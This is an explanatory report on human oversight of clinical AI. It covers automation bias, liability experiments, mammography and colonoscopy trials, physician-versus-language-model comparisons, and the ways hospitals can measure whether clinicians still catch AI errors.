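Jurors judged the radiologist more harshly when the AI had flagged the abnormality. Disclosing that half of the AI's flags were false removed this effect in the brain bleed case but made little difference in the cancer case. Michael Bernstein, the lead author, told Brown University that people often assume AI gets everything right, and have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it once they know it makes mistakes.

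A simple calculation shows how such a penalty could push a radiologist towards deference. Let *p* be the chance, in her judgement, that a flagged spot is real, *L* the cost to her of missing a real finding, and *R* the cost to her of ordering an unnecessary scan. If she considered only her own interests, she would dismiss the flag when

*p* < *R* / *L*

In the brain bleed case, the flag raised the share of jurors who sided against the radiologist by a factor of about 1.3 (72.9 divided by 56.3). If *L* rises by the same factor, a radiologist who used to dismiss anything below a 2% chance will now dismiss only anything below about 1.5%. She will order more scans even though she reads the images the same way. *R* is small for her partly because most of the burden of false alarms falls on patients, who go through the follow-up tests.

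Disclosing error rates weakens the pressure to accept the AI's flags, but it also weakens the legal reason to search carefully when the AI has flagged nothing. When jurors learned that only 1% of the AI's negative results were wrong, 34.0% sided against a radiologist who had missed the bleed along with the AI, compared with 56.3% when the radiologist had worked without AI.

The participants were members of the public who read a short vignette, which is very different from sitting through a trial, and most malpractice claims settle out of court. The experiment also did not measure radiologists' behavior, which depends on what they believe a jury would decide.

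Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer may offer some legal protection. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up study in which 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had dismissed a correct AI flag for a brain bleed. Nearly 75% found that he had failed in his duty of care if he had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% if he had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. A hospital that withholds the AI's result until radiologists have first read the scan could therefore make it less risky for them to disagree with a flag.

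It is unknown whether a double reading also reduces liability when the AI misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026). The record of the first reading could even count against the radiologist. If she noted a suspicious area but dropped it after seeing that the software had marked nothing, the record would show that she had found the cancer and dismissed it. Knowing this might make her slower to abandon a correct finding.

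## Is a human check worth having when the AI is more accurate than the clinician?

A clinician who is less accurate than an AI can still improve its results if she overrides it in the right cases, but she can also worsen them by rejecting correct answers. This risk grows as the AI becomes more accurate, because she has more correct answers to reject and fewer errors to catch.

### When review raises accuracy

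The condition given earlier for missed cancers applies to an AI's answers in general. With *e* for the AI's error rate, and *c* and *f* again for the clinician's catch rate and false override rate, her review changes accuracy by:

change in accuracy = *e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *f*

Review raises accuracy only if the result is positive.

If an AI is right 95% of the time, a clinician who catches 40% of its errors corrects 2 answers in every 100. If she also rejects 3% of its correct answers, she introduces 2.85 new errors, and accuracy falls by 0.85 percentage points. A clinician who catches 60% of the errors and rejects 1% of the correct answers corrects 3 answers and introduces 0.95 new errors, which raises accuracy by 2.05 percentage points.

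On a yes-or-no question, a clinician meets the condition if more than half of her overrides are right. The first clinician is right in 41% of her overrides and the second in 76%. But if the hospital switched to an AI that was right 99% of the time, then in every 100 cases the second clinician would correct 0.6 wrong answers and change 0.99 right answers to wrong ones. She would lower accuracy even though her catch rate and false override rate had not changed.

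Two experiments described earlier allow the same calculation with real clinicians. In both, the AI alone would have been more accurate than the clinicians using it. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the language model was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, and the physicians reached the right answer in 31 of those 92 (a catch rate of 34%). They reached the wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where the model was right (a false override rate of 10%). The model alone would have scored 87.5%, about five points more than the physicians did with its help. In the lung pathology trial, the AI was right in 97.7% of readings, and the pathologists working with it were right in 91.7%.

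More experience with an AI might narrow these gaps. The physicians in Chanda's study never learned whether the AI's recommendations were correct, so they had little basis for deciding how much to trust it.

Overall accuracy also counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. Suppose radiologists reviewing the AI's results on 10,000 mammograms spare 100 healthy women a recall but dismiss two cancers that the AI had found. Accuracy rises by almost one percentage point, but the review is worth having only if missing a cancer is less than 50 times as harmful as recalling a healthy woman. A screening programme therefore needs to count the errors that review corrects and introduces separately for women with and without cancer, and decide how many false alarms it would accept to find one more cancer.

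### Whole screening programmes

The Swedish MASAI trial compared AI-supported reading with standard double reading. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the standard group.

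*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists did 44% less reading with AI.

The cancers counted as missed are interval cancers, which appear before the next screening round. Most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening, about 1.4 more per 1,000 women. Interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000 (from 1.76 to 1.55), a difference that could be due to chance. Many of the additional cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. He also reports that the AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive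 (75 against 89) or larger than 2 cm (38 against 48 at stage T2 or above), which suggests that at least some of the earlier detection was useful.

These results are compatible with the strong automation bias seen in laboratory experiments, because AI errors are common in those experiments but rare in screening. MASAI's reading rule also limited the harm from deferring to the AI, since two radiologists read the examinations that received the top score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of Norwegian screening data, found that the software version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers detected at screening. If Swedish mammograms were similar, about seven in eight detectable cancers went to two radiologists, and only the remaining eighth depended on a single radiologist reading an examination with a lower score.

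MASAI shows that giving radiologists this software was worthwhile, but not that the radiologists improved on the software, because the software did not decide alone in any group.

ScreenTrustCAD, another prospective trial, did make that comparison. According to the systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did (95% confidence interval 0% to 9% more). AI alone found 2% fewer (from 7% fewer to 4% more). By these estimates, one radiologist plus AI found about 6% more cancers than AI alone, but the intervals are wide, so the true difference could be much smaller.

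That contribution also took fairly little time. Reading a screening mammogram takes 30 to 60 seconds, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, so one radiologist needs roughly 80 to 170 hours to read mammograms for 10,000 women. If two radiologists would find 60 cancers among those women, the ScreenTrustCAD ratios imply that one radiologist's reading adds between three and four cancers to the software's total, or one for about every 25 to 45 hours of reading. The reading-time study also found that halving the time spent on screen reading would have only a low to moderate effect on the total workload of Norwegian breast radiologists, who spend much of their time on other work.

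### Physicians with language models

Human review has looked less useful in trials of written cases. In 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six cases, with or without GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the group as 26 attending physicians and 24 residents. GPT-4 alone scored 92% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 76% for physicians who had access to it and 74% for those who did not. The difference between the two groups of physicians was not statistically significant.

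Several later trials also compared all three arrangements. The first three rows of the table come from *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a commentary in *Nature Medicine*.

| Task and model | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning, GPT-4 (Goh and colleagues, 2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management decisions, GPT-4 (Goh and colleagues, 2025) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
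| Correct diagnosis among the top ten, PaLM 2 (McDuff and colleagues, 2025) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Diagnostic reasoning, customised GPT-4 (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% to 90% |
| Dermatology questions, Llama 4 with sources (Chanda and colleagues) | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The AI alone had the highest score every time, although its lead over assisted physicians was negligible for management decisions and not statistically significant in Everett and colleagues' trial. The physicians in that trial used a system designed to show where they and the model disagreed. This may be why they came closer to the model's score than Goh's physicians did in 2024, but the two trials also differed in other ways.

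These models are all old now. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025, updated 2026) tested a much newer one, GPT-5.4, with 101 US generalist physicians. Each physician wrote plans for six cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. The cases came from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Specialists had rated the possible actions in each case for benefit and harm, and an automated grader scored the plans against those ratings.

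Physicians scored higher with AI than without it, but still lower than many AI systems working alone. They exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with the model per case and left many of its appropriate suggestions out of their plans. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the model alone. So the physicians knew things that the model had left out, and the combination fell short mainly because they used too little of its advice.

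The scoring probably exaggerated the AI's lead. It rewarded complete plans, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which physicians may not have thought they needed to write down. The grader also tended to count an action as missing if the plan only implied it. But incomplete plans were a weakness of the AI systems too. Omissions made up more than 80% of the potentially severe errors across the systems tested, and a reviewing physician can catch an omission only by thinking of the missing action herself.

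Two broader reviews found a similar pattern. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, not all medical, which found that people working with AI usually did better than people alone but on average slightly worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, which likewise found that clinician-AI teams beat both the clinician and the AI less often than expected.

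In August 2026, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues used evidence of this kind to argue in the medical journal *JAMA* that once AI is consistently better than physicians, having humans correct its errors is likely to make care worse. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* applies this argument to taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. Vinod Khosla, a co-author, is a venture capitalist whose firm hosts the essay on its website.

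Sumant Ranji, a physician who also worked on NOHARM, objects that better performance on measurable tasks does not always make patients healthier. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics in which a language model improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The trial is a good reason to demand studies that measure patients' health, but it is weaker evidence against AI acting alone, because the Kenyan system advised clinicians, who made the decisions. Ranji's standard also applies to human review, which hospitals adopted without showing that it improves outcomes.

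The written cases also favour AI in a way that no scoring rule can fix, because someone has already examined the patient, decided which facts matter and typed them up. In a 2026 study in *Science*, Brodeur and colleagues used 76 real emergency cases. OpenAI's o1 model gave an exact or near-exact diagnosis in 67.1% of them, compared with 55.3% for physicians. The model still had a clear lead, but it worked only from text, and the study did not test physicians and AI together.

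### A clinician on every case

The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that physicians "have to be in the loop" because health care is delivered to people (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). The association's framework gives physicians lasting responsibility for clinical judgement, human connection and the proper use of technology. A more practical reason for keeping them involved is that a physician can know things that aren't in the record, such as that a patient has stopped taking a medicine. ScreenTrustCAD also suggests that even a radiologist working from the same images finds some cancers that good software misses.

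However, requiring a clinician to review every case does not ensure that her review improves the result. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., *The Lancet*, 2026) argues that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce oversight to cursory approval. Even a careful reviewer can lower accuracy if she rejects too many correct answers, as the pathologists did. Neither problem is a reason for her to stop talking to patients or explaining diagnoses. Those tasks are most of what Whyte is defending, and she can do them without having the final say on every image.

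### Attention where the AI is unsure

A hospital could instead send clinicians only the cases in which the AI is least certain. Suppose the AI with 95% accuracy flags 20 cases in every 100, and these contain three of its five errors. The first clinician in the earlier example now reviews only those 20, with the same 40% catch rate and 3% false override rate. She corrects 1.2 answers and spoils 0.5, so accuracy rises by about 0.7 percentage points. It fell by 0.85 points when she reviewed every case, because she had 95 correct answers to spoil rather than 17.

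In a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School and his team found that AI assistance brought no average improvement because the radiologists gave its output too little weight, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. Assistance helped most when the clinician was uncertain and the AI was confident. Rajpurkar therefore suggests that AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they are unsure.

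The arrangement fails when the AI is confident and wrong. In the example, two errors in every 100 cases are among the 80 that nobody reviews. The 20 cases the clinician does review may also be harder than average for people, which would put the clinician's catch rate below 40%.

In screening data, confident errors are common among interval cancers, which matter most here. Only about 45% of interval cancers in the Norwegian study had received the software's top score. Some of the rest were probably not visible at the time, but the radiologists missed any that were, and the software scored them below its top category. A newer version of the software raised the share of screen-detected cancers with the top score from 87.1% to 93.5%, but did not change the share for interval cancers.

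Researchers are also trying to make software report how reliable each of its readings is. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes one such mammography system, presented at a radiology conference in December 2026. It had a sensitivity of 93%, and 94.6% of the women it cleared were free of cancer. In a screening population with 6 cancers per 1,000 women, clearing everyone would be right 99.4% of the time. The test must therefore have included a much higher proportion of cancers than a screening population has, and the system's estimates of its own reliability may not hold in screening.

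### AI acting alone

Some programmes let software clear patients with no human reading. In a prospective Spanish study led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, radiologists read only about a third of the mammograms, and the software cleared the rest. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the programme detected 15% more cancers. It also recalled nearly 15% more women, so the study did not meet its goal of showing that recalls were no worse than with standard reading.

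*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) reports a retrospective analysis of 30,724 Norwegian examinations. It suggests that having radiologists read only high-risk examinations, and leaving the rest unread, could cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had detected. In a programme that detects 60 cancers per 10,000 women, that is one or two missed cancers per 10,000. Radiologists might make up for this if they spent the time saved on examinations that are more likely to show cancer.

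There is similar evidence from other specialties. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review, found that software could handle an average of 42.3% of chest X-rays without a radiologist, with a sensitivity of 97.8%. In the same review, radiologists' sensitivity ranged from 53.6% to 95.5%, depending on their experience and the disease. Sánchez describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which a system diagnosed eye disease without a specialist checking its results. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%.

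But average accuracy on past data doesn't protect against a new kind of failure. If a hospital buys a different scanner or the vendor updates the software, the AI might start to miss a type of tumour it used to find. That fault would affect every patient the AI clears, not just one radiologist's patients. If nobody reads those patients' images, the first sign may be a rise in interval cancers a year or two later.

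A clinician who reviews every case may not notice such a failure either. Sánchez describes a sepsis prediction model that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, and the clinicians who saw its output every day had not detected the problem. Sepsis alerts are harder to judge than images, since a patient may deteriorate or recover for many reasons, but the failure was exposed only when the model's predictions were systematically compared with what happened to patients.

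A human check can therefore have a value that the override formula leaves out, because it can reveal that the AI's error rate has changed. The readings must be independent, because if radiologists see the software's output and defer to it, their agreement will look reassuring even as the software gets worse. A hospital could have radiologists read a random sample of the cleared images without the AI's output, which would cost much less than having them read every image. But this check would still miss a cancer that both radiologists and the software tend to overlook, and that cancer would be found only when the patient developed symptoms or had another test.

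### Who answers for the errors

In *Clinician in the loop* (*The BMJ*, 2026), David Toro-Tobon and colleagues object to making clinicians guarantee the safety of AI. They describe an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule with ultrasound and judges it a benign cyst. An AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she may be liable if the AI turns out to be right. They argue that this arrangement shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, who cannot reliably detect the errors of complex systems while also caring for patients.

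Adler-Milstein and colleagues made part of this argument in 2024 when they called for better design instead of reliance on vigilance. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a related commentary, which says that for oversight to work, a clinician needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. A doctor can acquire some of the knowledge herself, but the other three depend largely on her employer.

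Developers and hospitals are also better placed than any one doctor to prevent errors, since they can test a system on thousands of cases and change or withdraw it. But making them liable would not help the endocrinologist determine whether this nodule is cancer. A developer liable for missed cancers but not for needless biopsies would also have reason to design its software to flag more nodules, just as fear of a lawsuit can push a radiologist to order more scans. And if the developer, the hospital and the doctor shared responsibility, each might assume that another was checking.

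According to epocrates's summary of the *JAMA* essay, regulation and liability rules are currently based on human supervision, and insurers have no payment category for care delivered without a clinician. Hospitals therefore have legal and financial reasons to keep a doctor's name on every result, whether or not the doctor's review makes the result more accurate.

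## How can a hospital tell whether oversight still works, and keep it working?

The easiest figure for a hospital to collect is how often its clinicians agree with the AI. On a yes-or-no question, where *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the clinicians' catch rate and *f* their false override rate:

agreement = 1 − *e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *f*

A hospital cannot tell from the agreement rate in its log whether the AI has improved or radiologists are catching fewer of its errors. Suppose the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and radiologists catch 60% of its errors and reject 1% of its correct answers. They then agree with it in 96% of cases. If agreement rises to 97.8% a year later, the cause could be an update that cut the AI's error rate to 2%, or a fall in the radiologists' catch rate from 60% to 25% with no change in the AI.

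*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) considers a clinician who accepts 95% of an AI's recommendations without evaluating them. Her acceptances contain almost no information about whether the advice was good, but a system that learns from clinicians' choices would count them as endorsements.

Logs that rely on clinicians pressing a button may also over-represent errors. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*. One said that an agree-or-disagree button is "not monitoring", because only some people click it, and they tend to click for errors and not for normal results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking clinicians to document their reasons both when they agree and when they disagree. In breast screening, each reader would have to write thousands of explanations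 a year, and these would probably soon turn into a stock phrase.

### Better measures

A hospital can use the catch rate and the false override rate to tell whether the AI has improved or the reader has become less attentive, but it can calculate them only if it finds out who had the disease. In breast screening, biopsies show which of the recalled women had cancer. Some of the cancers that both the software and the reader missed are diagnosed before the next screening, as interval cancers. A specialist then has to review the earlier mammogram for each interval cancer, because some were not visible at the time.

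Even research studies often don't follow up patients with negative results. Only seven of 13 studies in the systematic review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* linked women with negative results to a cancer registry. The other six counted only cancers found at screening, so they could not include cancers that everyone had missed.

Testing readers without AI on a set of cases gives results much sooner and helps to separate a loss of skill from a loss of attention. Reading time is available immediately, and is most useful to track on examinations where the AI has marked nothing, since readers have to search those images without any prompt. *ESR Essentials*, European guidance on software that outlines organs and tumours, similarly warns that automation bias may be the cause if radiologists' final outlines increasingly match those of the same AI model while they spend less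 time adjusting them.

Faster reading is a reason to check whether oversight has weakened, but it isn't proof. English mammogram readers sped up considerably over long sessions without finding fewer cancers, and radiologists who spend less time adjusting outlines may just have stopped making trivial corrections.

### When the AI shapes the answer key

Among the radiologists whom Chow and colleagues interviewed, the most common way to monitor AI was to compare its results with the radiology reports afterwards, treating the reports as the truth. This works if the radiologists wrote their reports without seeing the AI's output. If they saw it, the audit misses any AI errors they failed to catch, because their reports repeat those errors.

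In the earlier invented example, the software misses 10 of 100 cancers, and the radiologist catches three of those but dismisses two of the 90 the software marked. Her reports therefore contain 91 cancers, of which the software marked 88. The audit measures the software's sensitivity as 97%, although its true sensitivity is 90%. It also measures her catch rate as 100%, because it counts only the missed cancers that appear in her reports, and those are the three she caught. If she became so deferential that her oversight failed completely and she caught none of the ten, the software's measured sensitivity would rise to 100%.

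The damage can spread if developers retrain the software on those reports. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) warns that a model retrained on its own suggestions could become more confident in its mistakes.

*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) tested how much the choice of answer key matters. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with AI and once without, in random order and 28 days apart. In the AI sessions, they recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer. The AI had learned from the labels in a public X-ray collection, and the researchers chose the images so that it disagreed with those labels on 15 of the 50.

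AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when their answers were scored against the public labels. A radiologist and two radiology residents graded the same X-rays without seeing the labels or the AI's output, and judged 23 of them too ambiguous to call. On the other 27, accuracy was 78.4% without AI and 80.8% with it, and the main analysis found no significant difference. Most of the apparent benefit came from the 23 ambiguous X-rays, where the AI moved students towards the public label.

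The choice of answer key also changed how well the students appeared to oversee the AI. For the same decisions on the same 27 X-rays, the reported figures imply that the students caught 56% of the AI's errors according to the public labels and 65% according to the panel.

The study does not show that the panel was right, since its three members often disagreed before they conferred. The participants also had no medical training, and this AI had not influenced the public labels. The experiment therefore shows how sensitive these measures are to the answer key, but does not measure the contamination that would occur in a hospital.

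A hospital can avoid the problem by checking the AI against something its output did not influence, such as a cancer registry or a second reading by people who have not seen that output. Biopsy results only partly solve it, because women whom both the reader and the software cleared do not have biopsies.

Outcomes can be misleading too. If an alert correctly warns of sepsis and prompt treatment prevents it, the alert looks like a false alarm. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) describes this problem, and *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) adds that the resulting bias can change as clinicians alter how they use the software. A hospital could then mistake a change in clinicians' behaviour for a change in the AI.

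Some hospitals want to use language models to extract diagnoses from reports, which would make large audits cheaper. Rare diseases make this difficult. Among 10,000 screening reports containing 60 cancers, a model that misread 1% of the normal reports as cancer would add 99 false cancers to the answer key. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) warns that such errors can distort the measured performance of the AI under audit. A person would need to check every extracted cancer, and even perfect extraction would miss any cancer the report didn't mention.

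### Regular work without AI

Scheduled sessions without AI could both preserve and measure unaided skill, but the evidence that they preserve it is weak. The Polish and Japanese endoscopists both continued to do some colonoscopies without AI, yet unaided detection fell in Poland and was maintained in Japan. Neither study randomly assigned endoscopists to such sessions.

These sessions also take a long time to yield a reliable measurement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the polyp detection rate from 30% to 25%, a hospital needs about 1,250 colonoscopies before the fall and 1,250 after it. An endoscopist who does eight unaided colonoscopies a week for 45 weeks a year would need about three and a half years to complete each set. Ten endoscopists together would need about four months per set.

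Pedersen and colleagues' results for individual endoscopists show how uncertain smaller samples are. One experienced endoscopist found polyps in 78 of 216 examinations before using AI (36.1%) and in 74 of 260 after it was removed (28.5%). By the usual statistical standard, even a drop that large could be due to chance.

Patients examined in an unaided session may also lose the AI's benefits. Staged disclosure would largely avoid this in radiology, but it is impractical in live colonoscopy.

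Airlines have a similar problem, because autopilots fly most of a typical flight. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. In 2014, Casner and colleagues published *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their instrument scanning and hand control were mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments.

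If medicine is similar, endoscopists will keep their skill at steering the instrument, which AI does not do for them, but their searching and judgement are more likely to decline. The pilots' results do not show that scheduled hand-flying prevents the decline, because the experiment did not assign any pilots to practise. Cognitive World's *Deskilling Healthcare* (2025), an opinion piece, suggests regular training in making clinical decisions without AI, but points out that airline simulators often include the same automation as the aircraft, so simulator time is not always practice without it.

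### Test sets, feedback and workload

The UK already has an external test for mammogram readers. In the PERFORMS scheme, readers in the national screening programme judge sets of difficult mammograms with known outcomes and see how they compare with their colleagues. Because everyone reads the same cases, a department can tell a weak reader from one who had hard cases that year.

An ordinary test set contains few cancers that the software misses, and those are the cases that matter most for oversight. If a set has 30 cancers and the software misses 10% of them, only three can show whether a reader would catch its errors. A set designed to test oversight would need many more cancers that the hospital's own software misses. Even then, it would measure what readers can do when they know they are being tested. The radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues missed far fewer cancers in the laboratory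 than in the clinic, so a good test score is evidence of skill but not of everyday attention.

Telling readers about AI errors they missed takes little effort, and some departments already do something similar. Chow and colleagues describe local AI leads with time set aside to review cases colleagues flag and explain to all users what may be causing the errors. One radiologist said that regular feedback keeps people reporting errors, while those who get it only once or twice go back to their routine. This is one person's experience, and it concerns reporting errors rather than catching them. Reviewing only flagged cases also misses the errors nobody noticed. Reviewing interval cancers together would show readers some of those errors, though a year or more late.

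The evidence for limiting workload is unclear. *ESR Essentials* lists high workload among the causes of automation bias, but Rosbach and colleagues found conflicting results in earlier research on time pressure. The countdown in their own experiment did some harm, whereas long sessions did not seem to hurt English mammogram readers. A limit on cases per hour might therefore help more than a limit on session length, but this has yet to be tested with clinicians who use AI every day.

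AI may also leave clinicians with too little work to maintain their skill. If AI cut reading by 44%, as in the MASAI trial, and the same readers shared the rest, a reader at the English minimum of 5,000 women a year would drop to 2,800. The programme would have to use fewer readers, lower the minimum, or make up the difference with test cases.

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum for the safe and effective use of AI, which Pedersen and colleagues cite as a response to unresolved questions about how endoscopists and AI interact. A curriculum can give departments a common standard for what endoscopists should know, but it may not help them catch more errors, since general teaching about AI's weaknesses had little measurable effect in the trials described earlier.

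### What hospitals had in place by late 2026

The Mayo Clinic has one of the most detailed published programmes. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that the clinic runs 17 imaging algorithms of its own more than 10,000 times a week. For four of them, radiologists accept the output, reject it or send it back for correction, and the software records each choice. Staff receive automatic alerts about technical failures, review usage every week on control charts (graphs that show when a figure leaves its normal range), and must review every algorithm once a year.

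This monitoring has found faults. Weekly runs of two algorithms dropped to zero because images had stopped reaching them. A sudden rise in radiologists' responses to another algorithm came from one new user who was responding to its results by mistake, which shows that logs can be misleading. The programme monitors the algorithms and how much people use them, but Cook and colleagues report no measure of how often radiologists catch errors. Most of the algorithms also outline organs or process images rather than diagnose disease.

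Other named hospitals have published less. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health, a US hospital system, scrutinises every AI tool before trainees can use it. According to *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Duke Health's chief health information officer, Eric Poon, was still asking in November which skills clinicians need to retain. Nabil Chehade of the MetroHealth System in Ohio was less worried. He recalled fearing that surgeons trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong, until better technology made that rarely necessary. His example is reassuring only if AI similarly becomes able to handle its own errors.

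Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), whose team included staff from NHS hospitals in Leeds, Glasgow and London, tested the feasibility of a shared monitoring service in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, but only in simulation. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes software that records whether clinicians agree with the AI, their corrected answer, their reason for uncertainty and what they did next. If performance falls below a set limit, the AI goes back to running silently while staff retest it. The corrected answers are more useful than an agreement rate alone, although they still come from clinicians who have seen the AI's output.

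Many hospitals probably do much less. Ten of the 16 radiologists in Chow's study were not monitoring AI in 2024, mainly because their projects were still at an early stage. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, reports that none of the 12 studies in a review of clinical AI described a formal way for clinicians to continue oversight after launch. Some of the hospitals in those studies may have had one that was not mentioned.

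### A yearly review

Suppose a breast screening department examines 40,000 women a year. Eight readers each examine 5,000 of them, with the software's marks visible and no second reader. The women have 240 cancers, of which the software misses 24, and it marks about 2,200 examinations in all. The department compares two consecutive years, using invented figures:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | When the department knows |
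|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the software | 95.6% | 96.2% | At once |
| Median reading time, unmarked examinations | 40 seconds | 33 seconds | At once |
| Women recalled although the software marked nothing | 380 | 230 | At once |
| Unaided sensitivity on an external set of cancers that the software misses | 70% | 69% | At once |
| Software's missed cancers that readers caught | 17 of 24 | 12 of 24 | After follow-up |
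| Correctly marked cancers that readers dismissed | 4 of 216 | 5 of 216 | After follow-up |

The fall in the catch rate from 71% to 50% is weak evidence of a real decline. If the readers' true catch rate had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in seven. At 24 AI errors a year, the department would need nearly four years of data from before the change and as much again from after it to detect such a fall reliably. The vendor would probably have updated the software several times by then. The department also has to wait for the next screening round, two or three years later in many countries, to learn about most of the cancers that everyone missed.

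Checking a random sample of examinations on which the software and the first reader agreed would not help much. In the second year, both cleared roughly 37,600 examinations, and 12 cancers were missed among them. If a second radiologist reread 2,000 of these examinations, the sample would contain on average 0.6 of the missed cancers, and she might overlook any that it did contain.

The fall in recalls of unmarked women is much clearer. If recalls vary only by chance, a department that expects 380 a year should almost never see fewer than about 320, so a fall to 230 is a good reason to act without waiting for the cancer figures. The readers may have become careless, or they may have learned to leave harmless spots alone. In both years, about one in 20 of these recalls led to a cancer diagnosis.

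The department could learn more from a small reader study. It would collect 40 old cancers that the software missed, mix them with normal mammograms, and have each reader judge half with the software's output visible and half without it, swapping the halves between readers. That would give 160 readings of missed cancers in each condition, which is more than the software's errors in routine work would provide in six years.

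If readers found 70% of the cancers without the AI output and 50% with it, they would probably be deferring to the AI or searching less, and the department could hide the output until they had recorded a judgement. If they did poorly in both conditions, they would need practice and teaching. If they did well in both, they might still be less careful in routine work than in a test, and the most direct way to check would be to plant errors in the output they see during routine work.
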